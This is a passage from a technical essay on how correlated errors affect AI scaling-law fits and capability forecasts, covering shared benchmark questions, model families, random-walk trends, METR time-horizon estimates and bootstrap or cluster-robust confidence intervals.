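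Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, demonstrate this difference with 15 models and 529 questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. Across questions, errors had a correlation of 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for two answers from different models. Fortuna and Bertalanič also subtracted from each answer's error the same model's average error on that question within the same run, since some models' runs used different prompts. With the question and run fixed in this way, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated (between −0.01 and 0.03), so the dependence comes mainly from the questions.

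Testing two models on the same questions makes their comparison more precise, because the common part of their errors cancels in the difference between their scores. If the errors have equal variances and a correlation of 0.4, the difference has a variance 40 percent smaller than if each model had answered its own set of questions. Shared questions also reduce the variance of the slope between a small model and a large one, although the errors of models far apart in accuracy are usually less correlated.

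### What a larger benchmark leaves behind

More questions of the same kind can't remove a mismatch between what a benchmark tests and what a developer trained its models to do. Suppose a family's scores on one benchmark typically differ from what its general ability would predict by $\tau$, and that this gap is the same for all models in the family. The covariance of two siblings' errors is then

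$$\frac{\text{Cov}(x_A, x_B)}{n} + \tau^2$$

If $\tau$ is three percentage points, $\tau^2$ is 0.0009. With the covariance of 0.1 used above, the first term is 0.0002 for 500 questions and 0.000008 for 12,032. If question sampling and mismatch are the only sources of error, the correlation between siblings rises from 0.79 to 0.99 as the benchmark grows. The larger test measures each model more precisely, which makes the family's shared deviation from the curve clearer.

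Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found signs of such a mismatch. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with the formula

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different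 things.

An analyst with question-level results can separate mismatch from chance in the choice of questions by splitting the benchmark at random into two halves, keeping questions about the same passage together. The analyst fits the scaling law to each half and compares one model's residual on the first half with its sibling's residual on the second. Because the two models have answered different questions, chance in the choice of questions can't make these residuals correlate. If they are still correlated across many pairs of siblings, the cause is something the siblings share, such as their training data.

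This check can't detect wrong answers in the key, because they affect both halves. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 models tested failed. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models gave the same answer and were marked wrong, but six of those questions had either a wrong key or more than one correct option. Agreement on an option marked wrong therefore helps to find faulty questions when checking scores.

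Faulty answer keys matter most for the strongest models. If 3 percent of the keys are wrong, a model that knows every answer will score about 97 percent. A curve that approaches 100 percent will then predict too high a score for all the best models, whichever company made them. A forecaster could mistake this shared shortfall for a slowdown in progress.

### When one model misses on several benchmarks

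Scores are correlated across benchmarks as well as across models. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. Some of this correlation arises because almost any two benchmarks will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025. Whether the residuals are independent depends on how much correlation remains after a scaling law has accounted for such differences.

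Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. The rank correlation between raw scores on two tasks averaged 0.64. Kearns then fitted a scaling curve for each task, with the number of parameters as the only predictor. The average correlation between the residuals was only somewhat lower, at 0.48. A model that did worse than its size would suggest on one task probably did so on the others too.

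With a correlation of 0.48, the formula for the effective sample size gives 1.7 for five tasks and 2.0 for all 19. Adding more tasks of this kind could not raise it above 2.1. The effective sample size would probably be higher with a better scaling law, because Kearns's curves ignore how much text each model was trained on. A model trained on unusually little text for its size would fall below all 19 curves, and a law that included the amount of text would remove that part of the correlation. The tasks also share a multiple-choice format, so errors might be less correlated across more varied benchmarks.

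Researchers disagree about what the common part represents. Earlier studies interpreted it as a general ability, similar to general intelligence in people. Kearns argues that it is mostly a stand-in for model size. In a statistical model fitted to the raw scores without information about size, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared, but size explained only 47 percent of the variation in that factor. After Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the largest component still accounted for about half of their total variance, down from 62 percent. Size is therefore an important part of the general factor, but other differences between models, such as the quality of their training data, must also raise or lower many scores together.

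A second, smaller factor appears to reflect the developer. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to find the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variance. The first component captured about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The second gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or carries out long tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

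The evidence for this second component is weak. It was only slightly larger than components found in random data. Many scores were also missing, and filling them in from the most similar models may have made models from one developer look more alike. Still, the pattern matches what Ho and colleagues found on individual benchmarks and fits Anthropic's known focus on coding. If it is real, removing general capability from the scores doesn't leave independent noise, because a new Claude model that does unexpectedly well on one computer-use test will probably do well on the others.

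Controlling for general capability can also reveal negative correlations. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) covers 51 models on tests of understanding the physical world, and attributes about half of the agreement between these tests to general capability. Scores on VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning in videos, and BLINK, which tests visual perception, were practically uncorrelated overall, but their correlation was −0.36 among models of equal general capability. A model that falls short on one of these two tests would therefore be expected to do slightly better than average on the other, so falling short on both is stronger evidence of a general weakness than falling short on two unrelated tests.

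How a shortfall appears also depends on which curve the analyst uses. Ho and colleagues' formula estimates each model's capability from that model's scores. If a model scores badly on every benchmark, its estimated capability falls until its positive and negative residuals roughly balance. Its scores can then fit the formula well even if the model is much weaker than its training compute would suggest. The shortfall shows up only when the analyst plots capability against compute or release date, where it counts as a single miss.

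### Why five missed benchmarks are not five misses

Suppose a new model falls below the fitted curve on five coding benchmarks. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, this would happen one time in 32. If they were normally distributed around zero and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, which is close to Kearns's estimate, it would happen one time in six.

Correlation also makes large misses in the same direction less surprising. If five scores are each 1.5 standard deviations too low and their errors are independent, the average error is about 3.4 of its own standard deviations below zero. An average at least that low has a probability of about 1 in 2,500. With a correlation of 0.48 between the errors, the average is only 2.0 standard deviations below zero, and the probability is about 1 in 40.

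Low scores on all five benchmarks make it more certain that this model is weak at coding, because a bad set of questions or a fault in one test is unlikely to explain all five. But they are much weaker evidence that the scaling law has stopped working, since a single cause, such as a training run that went badly or a developer's decision to focus on something else, could have lowered every score. To learn whether other models will also fall short, a forecaster needs results from other models, preferably from other developers.

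To allow for this, the analyst can estimate the correlations between benchmark residuals from earlier models. If $R_{bc}$ is the correlation between benchmarks $b$ and $c$, and all $K$ residuals are in units of their own standard deviations, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{b}\sum_{c} R_{bc}$$

This equals $1/K$ when errors are independent. Related models should not count as separate evidence when estimating the correlations, because otherwise a few large families could determine the estimates.

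Often there isn't enough data to estimate how residuals correlate across benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a capability scale for hundreds of models, leaves open whether capability has one dimension or several, because different benchmarks cover different models and the table of residual correlations has too many gaps. It is then safer to average the residuals within each group of related benchmarks, or to combine all the scores into one capability estimate and count one residual per model.

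## Checking trends over time for errors that persist

In a trend of capability against release date, the residuals are independent only if what pushes one model off the trend doesn't also affect later models. Luck on one test run doesn't carry over to the next model, but a better training method does because developers keep using it. Both can produce the same graph, but they call for very different forecasts.

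### A fixed line and a random walk

Let $y_t$ be the logarithm of the capability measure at step $t$, where a step might be one quarter. If errors are independent around a fixed line, then

$$y_t = a + \mu t + e_t$$

In a random walk with drift, each step starts from wherever the last one ended:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t = y_0 + \mu t + \sum_{i=1}^{t} n_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the average gain per step in both series, and $e_t$ and $n_t$ are independent shocks with standard deviation $\sigma$. With a fixed line, a model's distance from the line is its own error, while in a random walk it is the sum of every shock so far.

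If the newest AI model is 0.3 above the line, the fixed-line model predicts that the next AI model will be back on the line, while the random walk predicts that it will also be 0.3 above.

The uncertainty differs even more. With a known line, the forecast miss has variance $\sigma^2$ however far ahead the forecast reaches. In a random walk, a forecast $h$ steps ahead misses the next $h$ shocks, whose sum has variance $h\sigma^2$. The forecaster must also estimate the drift. The average of $T$ past steps has variance $\sigma^2/T$, and the forecast multiplies its error by $h$, so

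$$\text{Var}(\text{miss}) = \sigma^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{T}\right)$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, which is about 10 percent in natural logarithms, and $T = 16$, the standard deviation of the miss is:

| Steps ahead | Known line | Line fitted to 17 points | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.57 |

The models are almost impossible to tell apart one step ahead, but by sixteen steps ahead, one standard deviation in the random walk is a factor of about 1.8.

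An analyst cannot tell from the size of the residuals that the errors persist. If the analyst fits a line to 17 points from this random walk, the expected sum of squared residuals is $\sigma^2(17^2 - 4)/15$, or $19\sigma^2$. The usual formula then gives a residual standard deviation of about 0.11, close to what independent errors would produce. The textbook standard error for a forecast 16 steps ahead would be about 0.18, while the true standard error would be at least 0.57.

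The order of the residuals is more informative, but streaks are more common in a random walk. Six results in a row land above a known line about 1.6 percent of the time if the errors are independent and symmetric, and 23 percent of the time if they follow a random walk that starts on the line.

### How forecasts of other technologies turned out

Trends in AI capability are short, so much of the evidence on which model forecasts better comes from older technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 products, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each possible starting year, they estimated the drift and step size from the previous five yearly changes, then forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

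They divided each miss by the estimated step size to put all the technologies on one scale. With only $T = 5$ changes, that estimate is rough, which raises the expected square of the scaled miss by a factor of $(T-1)/(T-3) = 2$.

The misses grew with the horizon much as $h + h^2/T$ predicts. But the squared misses were about twice as large as a random walk with independent shocks would produce, even after the correction. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over into the following year's change:

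$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

Successive changes then have a correlation of $\theta/(1+\theta^2)$. Setting $\theta$ to 0 gives the ordinary random walk, and setting it to −1 gives independent errors around a fixed line.

Farmer and Lafond chose $\theta = 0.63$ to fit the misses, which implies a correlation of 0.45 between one year's change and the next. This value matched the misses well, even though a single constant had to work for 20 horizons. The forecasts overlapped, which made their misses correlated, so Farmer and Lafond simulated whole data sets with the same overlaps. The observed distribution of misses was consistent with $\theta = 0.63$.

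Estimating $\theta$ from the individual series gave a lower average of 0.25, or a correlation of 0.24 between successive changes. Yearly averaging alone could produce this, since successive changes in the yearly averages of a random walk have a correlation of about 0.25. So it isn't clear how much momentum the underlying progress had.

The evidence against a fixed line is stronger. Of the 45 technologies with usable estimates, 35 had a positive $\theta$. Another five had an estimate of −1, the fixed-line value, but those series had only 8 to 18 yearly observations, and Farmer and Lafond regard the estimates as unreliable.

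Correlated steps can change a forecast considerably. The cost of solar modules had fallen by about 10 percent a year, with a step size of 0.15. Using $\theta = 0.63$, Farmer and Lafond estimated a probability of about 5 percent that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. With $\theta = 0$, their formula gives about 1 percent.

Changing a trend's horizontal axis doesn't provide an independent check. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts' errors had the same sign and a similar size. Trends in AI capability against release date and against training compute may likewise have similar errors.

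These results may be a little too favourable to trend forecasting. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement over their full records, which included the years to be forecast. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop. Measures of AI progress may also make trend forecasting look too good if people focus on them because they have risen steadily.

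### Checking whether one gain predicts the next

The two models make different predictions about successive gains. Let $g_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$. With independent errors around a fixed line,

$$g_t = \mu + e_t - e_{t-1}, \qquad g_{t+1} = \mu + e_{t+1} - e_t$$

The error $e_t$ enters the two gains with opposite signs. A lucky model makes the gain before it look large and the gain after it look small. The covariance is $-\sigma^2$ and each gain has variance $2\sigma^2$, so the correlation is −0.5. In a random walk, the gains are $\mu + n_t$ and $\mu + n_{t+1}$, which share no shock, so their correlation is zero.

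A real series probably contains both kinds of error. If lasting shocks to capability have variance $\sigma_n^2$ and measurement errors have variance $\sigma_e^2$, the correlation is

$$-\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_n^2 + 2\sigma_e^2}$$

| What happens to a shock | Correlation of successive gains |
|---|---|
| It is gone by the next step | −0.50 |
| It lasts, but scores also have measurement errors of the same size | −0.33 |
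| Half of what is left disappears at each step | −0.25 |
| It lasts in full | 0 |
| It lasts, and another 63 percent of it arrives one step later | +0.45 |

This diagnostic needs a long series. With 16 gains, the estimated correlation has a standard error of up to about 0.25, and estimating the average gain biases the correlation estimate downward by roughly 0.06. An estimate of −0.2 would be compatible with every row except the last. Most of Farmer and Lafond's series were also too short for the standard tests for a random walk.

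The analyst can also compare changes over short and long intervals. With independent noise around a fixed line, a change over $k$ steps has variance $2\sigma^2$ for every $k$. In a random walk, it has variance $k\sigma^2$, so yearly changes should have four times the variance of quarterly ones. Both checks require equally spaced steps. AI models are released at irregular intervals, so the analyst should first pick evenly spaced dates and use the capability level at each one.

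### The 2022 dispute over successive gains

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 forum post, applied a similar check to many tasks from two benchmark collections, BIG-bench and MMLU. For each task, it compared the gain from a small language model to one with 7 billion parameters with the gain from that model to DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion. The correlation between the two gains was about zero. For three sizes of Google's PaLM model, the first gain explained only 4 percent of the variation in the second. The author wondered whether performance on a task behaves like a stock index, which rises over time in unpredictable steps.

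Commenters objected that the scores were noisy. Many MMLU tasks have only about 100 questions, and each model is one random outcome of training. The author replied that noise should make the correlation negative. Differences in how fast tasks improve would make it positive, but the two effects seemed unlikely to cancel every time.

In fact, they don't need to cancel exactly. Suppose each task improves by the same amount in both steps, and this amount has variance $V$ across tasks. With measurement errors of variance $\sigma_e^2$, the correlation between the two gains is

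$$\frac{V - \sigma_e^2}{V + 2\sigma_e^2}$$

This correlation is zero when $V = \sigma_e^2$, −0.2 when $V$ is half of $\sigma_e^2$, and 0.25 when $V$ is twice $\sigma_e^2$. With about 60 tasks, the standard error is 0.13, so both −0.2 and 0.25 are hard to distinguish from zero. A score of 50 percent on 100 questions has a standard error of five percentage points. If the true gains also differed between tasks by about five points, the correlation would be near zero even though some tasks consistently improved faster than others.

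The smallest models fit this explanation. They scored close to chance, so their gains were mostly noise, and the correlation for them was negative.

Another objection was that percentages compress differences near 0 and 100. The author repeated the Gopher analysis with log odds and still found no correlation, although one commenter thought the correlation in the PaLM results looked positive on that scale.

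The small number of model sizes is a more serious problem. Three models give only two gains per task, and splitting the benchmarks into more tasks adds no models. A correlation across tasks is also unaffected by anything that raises scores on all of them equally, as a shock to general capability would. We therefore can't tell from the post whether such shocks persist.

### Plotting only record-setting models

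Many graphs of AI progress include only the models that set a record, and this selection can make independent errors look like a random walk. Suppose developers release many models of equal true ability, whose scores differ only by exponentially distributed luck. Under that distribution, the expected margin over the old record is the same however high the old record was. The gains between records are then independent, and the records form an exact random walk with drift. An analyst who checked successive gains would find no correlation and might conclude that lasting progress had occurred.

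The dependence arises because a lucky high score remains the record until a later model beats it. If luck is normally distributed, the best score among 10 equally able models is on average 1.5 standard deviations above their true ability, and the best among 100 is 2.5 standard deviations above it.

*Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that luck alone produced the records on AI benchmarks. If attempts were made at a constant rate and their results always came from the same distribution, the wait between records would grow by a factor of about 2.7 each time. The actual waits were roughly constant or grew slowly, both on AI benchmarks and in speedrunning, where players try to finish a video game as fast as possible. So either typical results were improving or the number of attempts was growing quickly.

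Selection has little effect when the true gains between models are large compared with the variation in luck. If the true gain between two models is twice the standard deviation of the luck, the newer model outscores the older one 92 percent of the time, so most new models set records. If the gain is half the standard deviation, the newer model outscores the older one only 64 percent of the time.

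A record series also leaves out models that fall short of the record. Progress can therefore slow without producing a residual below the line, so the analyst should also check how long it has been since the last record. The size of the next record is hard to predict, too. In Erdil and Sevilla's model of AI benchmarks, the upper end of the 95 percent interval for the next improvement is about 54 times the lower end.

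It is better to choose models by a rule that ignores their scores, such as taking each developer's main release every six months. In its Time Horizon 1.1 update, METR (2026) leaves models far from the frontier out of the trend, so its residuals may contain some dependence from this selection.

### A shared error in METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon depends on estimates of how long people take to complete each task. METR averages the times of successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurement for 29 percent of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

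*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late November 2026) re-analysed the data with uncertain human times. The doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. Their confidence intervals widened by 14 percent, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

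If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too. On a logarithmic scale this is a shock common to every point, which moves the level of the trend but not its slope, so the doubling time doesn't change. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gives a doubling time of about four months. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would move the date at which the trend reaches a given horizon by about five months. The error therefore matters a great deal for judging which tasks a model can do today, but less for forecasting when horizons will be a hundred times as long as now.

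The error leaves the slope unchanged only if it is the same for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have used more skilled people for harder tasks, and the public data can't rule this out. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-minute tasks, but a typical professional would need twice the recorded time for 16-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between. The recorded times span 9.9 doublings, and the corrected ones would span 10.9. Horizons would then be growing about 10 percent faster than the graph shows, and a doubling time of 4 months would really be about 3.6. The error would not show up in the residuals, because it would change the slope and the data would still fit a straight line.

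### METR's checks of its own model

METR has already found one error that affected the slope. For each model, it fits the probability of success on a task that takes people time $t$:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026, the fit included a penalty term by mistake. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that removing the term lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent but had less effect on earlier ones. A 20 percent drop is about a third of a doubling. If the newest model's horizon dropped by that much, the oldest model's didn't change, and the effect grew steadily in between, a trend spanning eight doublings would become about 4 percent less steep.

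METR's confidence intervals don't measure how much of the error is shared across models, because METR resamples task families, tasks and attempts separately for each model. A resample with unusually easy tasks raises one model's horizon, but the calculation doesn't account for the same tasks raising the others. An analyst can preserve this shared error by repeatedly drawing a set of tasks, refitting every model on that set and then refitting the trend. The spread of the resulting slopes then properly reflects the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

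Errors in the longest tasks are a particular concern because they mainly affect the newest models' horizons. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of them. If the estimates for the rest are all too high, the newest models' horizons will be too long and the trend too steep.

The 80 percent time horizon does not independently confirm the trend. It equals $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, where $h$ is the 50 percent horizon. If $\beta$ were the same for all models, the ratio of the two horizons would be constant, and their trends would have identical residuals on a logarithmic scale. METR estimates $\beta$ separately for each model, which allows some differences. But as METR (2026) acknowledged in January, the statistical model has too few parameters to fit both ends of the success curve separately,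 so doing better on very hard tasks can lower an AI model's 80 percent horizon.

Repeated attempts by one model on one task also add less information than they appear to. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent given how long the task takes a human, about 60 percent of these sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83 percent. They call the independence assumption "certainly wrong" but note that the fitted success curves could still be right.

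They also found that the scale is uneven. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If steadily improving models pass through the 2-to-30-minute range at around the same time, their horizons jump together. An analyst could mistake the resulting streak of positive residuals for a burst of progress.

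This problem may have little effect on METR's published trend, because METR's method assumes that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted an estimate of underlying ability instead, the points were almost identical to METR's after rescaling. This supports the trend as a record of relative ability, but the horizons in minutes are less reliable for models in the uneven range. For six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates differed substantially from METR's, and some fell outside METR's 95 percent intervals.

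Newer models may be even harder to place on the trend. METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

Even with perfect measurements, the shape of the trend would remain uncertain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four plausible curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The curves agree about the past and predict withheld results about equally well, but they diverge strongly in the future, so all forecasts based on the wrong curve would share its error.

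## Fitting the law and its intervals when errors are dependent

Dependent errors usually distort the interval around a fitted curve more than the curve itself, so an analyst can often keep the curve and replace the interval. The main choice is which results to group as one unit.

Suppose 20 models come from four families of five, with an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and a within-family error correlation of 0.3. The average of their results then has a true standard error of $0.33\sigma$. The table shows the typical standard error from each method (the square root of its average variance estimate).

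| Method | Dependence it allows | Reported standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Refits to 90 percent subsamples, without rescaling | None | $0.07\sigma$ |
| Resampling single runs | None | $0.21\sigma$ |
| Wild bootstrap, independent signs | None | $0.21\sigma$ |
| Resampling whole families | Any within a family | $0.29\sigma$ |
| Wild bootstrap, one sign per family | Any within a family | $0.29\sigma$ |
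| Cluster-robust formula, with small-sample correction | Any within a family | $0.33\sigma$ |
| Mixed model with the right correlation | The pattern it specifies | $0.33\sigma$ |

If all 20 models also had a common shock with variance $0.1\sigma^2$, the true standard error would be $0.46\sigma$, but every figure in the table would stay the same.

### Resampling single runs

In an ordinary bootstrap, the analyst draws runs at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, refits the curve, and repeats this many times. The spread of the refitted constants gives the interval. Errors can have any distribution, and their variance can differ between runs, but the runs must be independent.

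McCourt and colleagues used this method for their models trained on simulated faulty hardware, with 1,500 resamples at each fault rate. They call the intervals conservative, meaning that they are, if anything, too wide. Their model sizes form a planned grid, and a resample that omits the largest models loses the only data that constrain that end of the curve. This effect is real but probably modest, because each of the largest sizes has four runs at a given fault rate. A resample of all 104 runs would miss all four runs of one such size about 1.7 percent of the time.

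Errors shared between runs can instead make the interval for the curve's level too narrow. Each setting has two runs with different seeds, and a learning rate poorly suited to that setting would hurt both. Resampling the runs separately treats their errors as independent, which could understate the interval's width by a factor of up to 1.4. Resampling each pair together would avoid this.

The problem is worse when many results come from one run. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, trained 30 small language models on simple stories and branched ten shorter versions off each, which gave 300 losses. Their bootstrap resamples the losses one at a time. If losses from the same run had a correlation of 0.5, the 300 would carry about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the interval for the curve's level would be too narrow by a factor of 2.3. Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues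 (2026), in *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, also resample configurations independently, even though many have the same early training. For example, their runs with 200 million and 400 million image presentations on the same data share the first 180 million.

Bootstrap resamples are not new experiments either. To compare two formulas, Bryant and Liu fitted both to each of 200 resamples, counted how often each predicted the held-out runs better, and tested the count as if it came from 200 independent coin tosses. The win rate is informative, but the p-value is not, because it depends on how many resamples the analyst draws. A formula needs to win about 62 percent of 200 comparisons to reach a p-value of 0.001, but 54 percent would be enough with 2,000 resamples, even though the analyst had trained no more models. In addition, one of Bryant and Liu's data sets has only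 four held-out runs, which every comparison reuses.

Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, used a variant that gives much narrower intervals. Their looped models use only some of their parameters for each token. They drew 90 percent of the observations without replacement, refitted the law, and repeated this 100 times. For an average of $n$ independent results, the variance between such subsamples of size $m = 0.9n$ is

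$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{9n}$$

The spread is therefore only a third of the standard error, even when the errors are independent. Chen and colleagues report the spread directly, with a 90 percent interval of 0.318 to 0.335 for the exponent that measures how much sparsity increases the benefit of looping. Tripling the distance from the estimate to each end of the interval gives roughly 0.30 to 0.35.

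This correction still assumes independence, but many of the losses probably come from the same training runs. The law was fitted to over 1,000 losses, while the listed sizes, data amounts, expert counts and numbers of passes make only 450 combinations. Chen and colleagues also found that all 100 refits recommended the same model designs. Any two subsamples share at least 80 percent of the full data, so this agreement is weaker evidence than 100 independent confirmations.

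### Changing the signs of the residuals

The wild bootstrap keeps every run in place and changes its error instead. The analyst multiplies each residual $e_i$ by a random sign $s_i$, adds it back to the fitted value, and refits the curve to

$$y_i^* = \hat{y}_i + s_i e_i$$

Every refit includes the largest models. Runs with large residuals still have large residuals in each refit, so the method allows errors with unequal variances. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) used 4,000 such refits for models trained on language and on random walks on graphs.

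Giving each run's residual an independent random sign removes any correlation between runs. If two runs in the same family have residuals of +0.02 and +0.03, their signs will agree in half the refits and differ in the other half, so the product of the new errors averages zero. If the whole family gets one sign, the product is always +0.0006. Using one sign per family therefore makes the method valid for errors shared within families, provided there are enough independent families.

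Barkeshli and colleagues say their intervals also don't account for the choice of fitting window, the range of runs included in the fit. The fitted constants were sensitive to this choice in nearly all cases. Such sensitivity is often a sign that the formula is slightly wrong, which would also make neighbouring residuals correlated.

A residual bootstrap, which moves residuals from one run to another, requires equal variances as well as independence. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *M3*, used one for a model that generates stock-market orders. From 20 losses, covering five model sizes and four amounts of data, they got a 95 percent interval of 0.26 to 0.51 for the model-size exponent. They note that the interval doesn't capture variation between training runs, because they had only one run per setting. The residuals contain some of that variation, but it can't be separated from errors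 in the formula.

### Resampling whole families

To account for shared errors, the analyst can resample whole families instead of individual models. Errors within a family can then be correlated in any way. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proves the equivalent result for test items that each supply several related measurements. If the items are independent, resampling whole items gives valid intervals as the number of items grows.

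Accounting for dependence can widen intervals only moderately. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares research proposals from four AI models, using 200 sets of related papers. Each set yields four proposals, which form six pairs. Resampling the 200 sets instead of the 1,200 pairs widened the intervals by 11 to 27 percent, so the pairs were as informative as roughly 750 to 970 independent ones. The ranking of the four models was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

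Some analysts resample twice. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) draws 53 top-level groups with replacement, then draws cases within each group. The second draw adds some variation that the group averages already contain. With families of five and a correlation of 0.3, it would make the interval for the overall average about 12 percent too wide. The paper notes that its method doesn't fully account for cases that appear in several groups. Benchmark scores have the same structure when models from different families answer the same questions.

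A bootstrap allows only for errors shared within the units it resamples. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* resamples 24 cells, each containing all the runs with one architecture and one compute budget, and gets an interval of 0.41 to 0.53 for the value of a repetition, $\varphi$. But the residuals suggested that runs with the same architecture also share errors across budgets, and this bootstrap treats those runs as independent. Fitting the lower and higher budgets separately gave 0.44 and 0.49. That is good evidence that $\varphi$ doesn't change much with scale, but an error specific to one architecture could affect both estimates. Resampling whole architectures would allow for such an error, but there are only four to resample.

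### Resampling blocks of time

For a trend over time, the natural unit to resample is a block of consecutive periods, say four quarters. The analyst joins randomly chosen blocks into a new series. Each block keeps models from the same and neighboring quarters together, so the method allows for shocks common to several developers and errors that persist for a few quarters. It assumes that dependence fades over the length of a block and that different periods behave alike.

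Short blocks lose part of the dependence. In the earlier example, a fading correlation of 0.5 triples the variance of an average. Blocks of four steps reproduce only a 2.06-fold increase, so the interval is about 17 percent too narrow. Resampling single points makes it 42 percent too narrow. Longer blocks capture more of the dependence but leave fewer blocks to draw from, and four years of quarterly data contain only four separate one-year blocks.

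Random-walk errors need a different procedure because they don't fade. The analyst should resample blocks of successive gains and add them up to rebuild the series, so that each shock persists.

### Cluster-robust standard errors and mixed models

Cluster-robust standard errors achieve much the same as resampling families, but with a formula. For a fitted straight line with slope $\hat{b}$, the estimated variance is

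$$\widehat{\text{Var}}(\hat{b}) = \frac{\sum_g \left[\sum_i (x_{ig} - \bar{x})\,e_{ig}\right]^2}{\left[\sum_{i,g} (x_{ig} - \bar{x})^2\right]^2}$$

where $e_{ig}$ is the residual of model $i$ in family $g$. The textbook formula in effect squares each model's contribution separately. Here the contributions are added within each family before squaring, so errors that push the slope in the same direction reinforce one another. For a power law, the analyst replaces $x_{ig} - \bar{x}$ with terms that measure how the curve responds to each constant.

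Clustering the standard errors by family doesn't change the fitted curve, and the analyst doesn't have to specify how errors within a family are related. But errors must be independent across families, and there must be a reasonable number of families. With $G$ families, a common correction multiplies the estimated variance by about $G/(G-1)$. Cameron and Miller also recommend taking the interval's multiplier from a t distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom. For a 95 percent interval with four families, the multiplier is 3.18 instead of 1.96.

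A mixed model describes the dependence explicitly. Cai and colleagues' law is one example, with random family levels and a common slope. The slope can vary randomly between families too:

$$y_{ig} = (a + \alpha_g) + (b + \beta_g)\,x_{ig} + \varepsilon_{ig}$$

Here $\alpha_g$ and $\beta_g$ are the family's departures from the average level and slope. The analyst estimates their variances along with $a$ and $b$.

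A mixed model changes the fitted curve as well as its interval. In a simple average, a developer with 12 models has 12 times the weight of a developer with one. In a mixed model with a within-family correlation of 0.3, it has only 2.8 times the weight, so developers with many models influence the curve much less.

The statistical model also gives different forecasts for known and new families. If a family's five models lie on average 0.10 above the curve, and the correlation is 0.3, the family's next model should lie about 0.068 above it. The other 0.032 is expected to be chance variation in the five individual models. For a new family, the forecast is the average curve, with a wider interval.

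In return, the analyst must assume that family effects are roughly normal and unrelated to model size. The second assumption often fails for published models, because a rich developer may have both larger models and better data. The estimated effect of size would then include some of the benefit of better data. The separate fixed levels described earlier avoid this bias in the slope, but can't be used to predict a new family.

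### The curve and the next result

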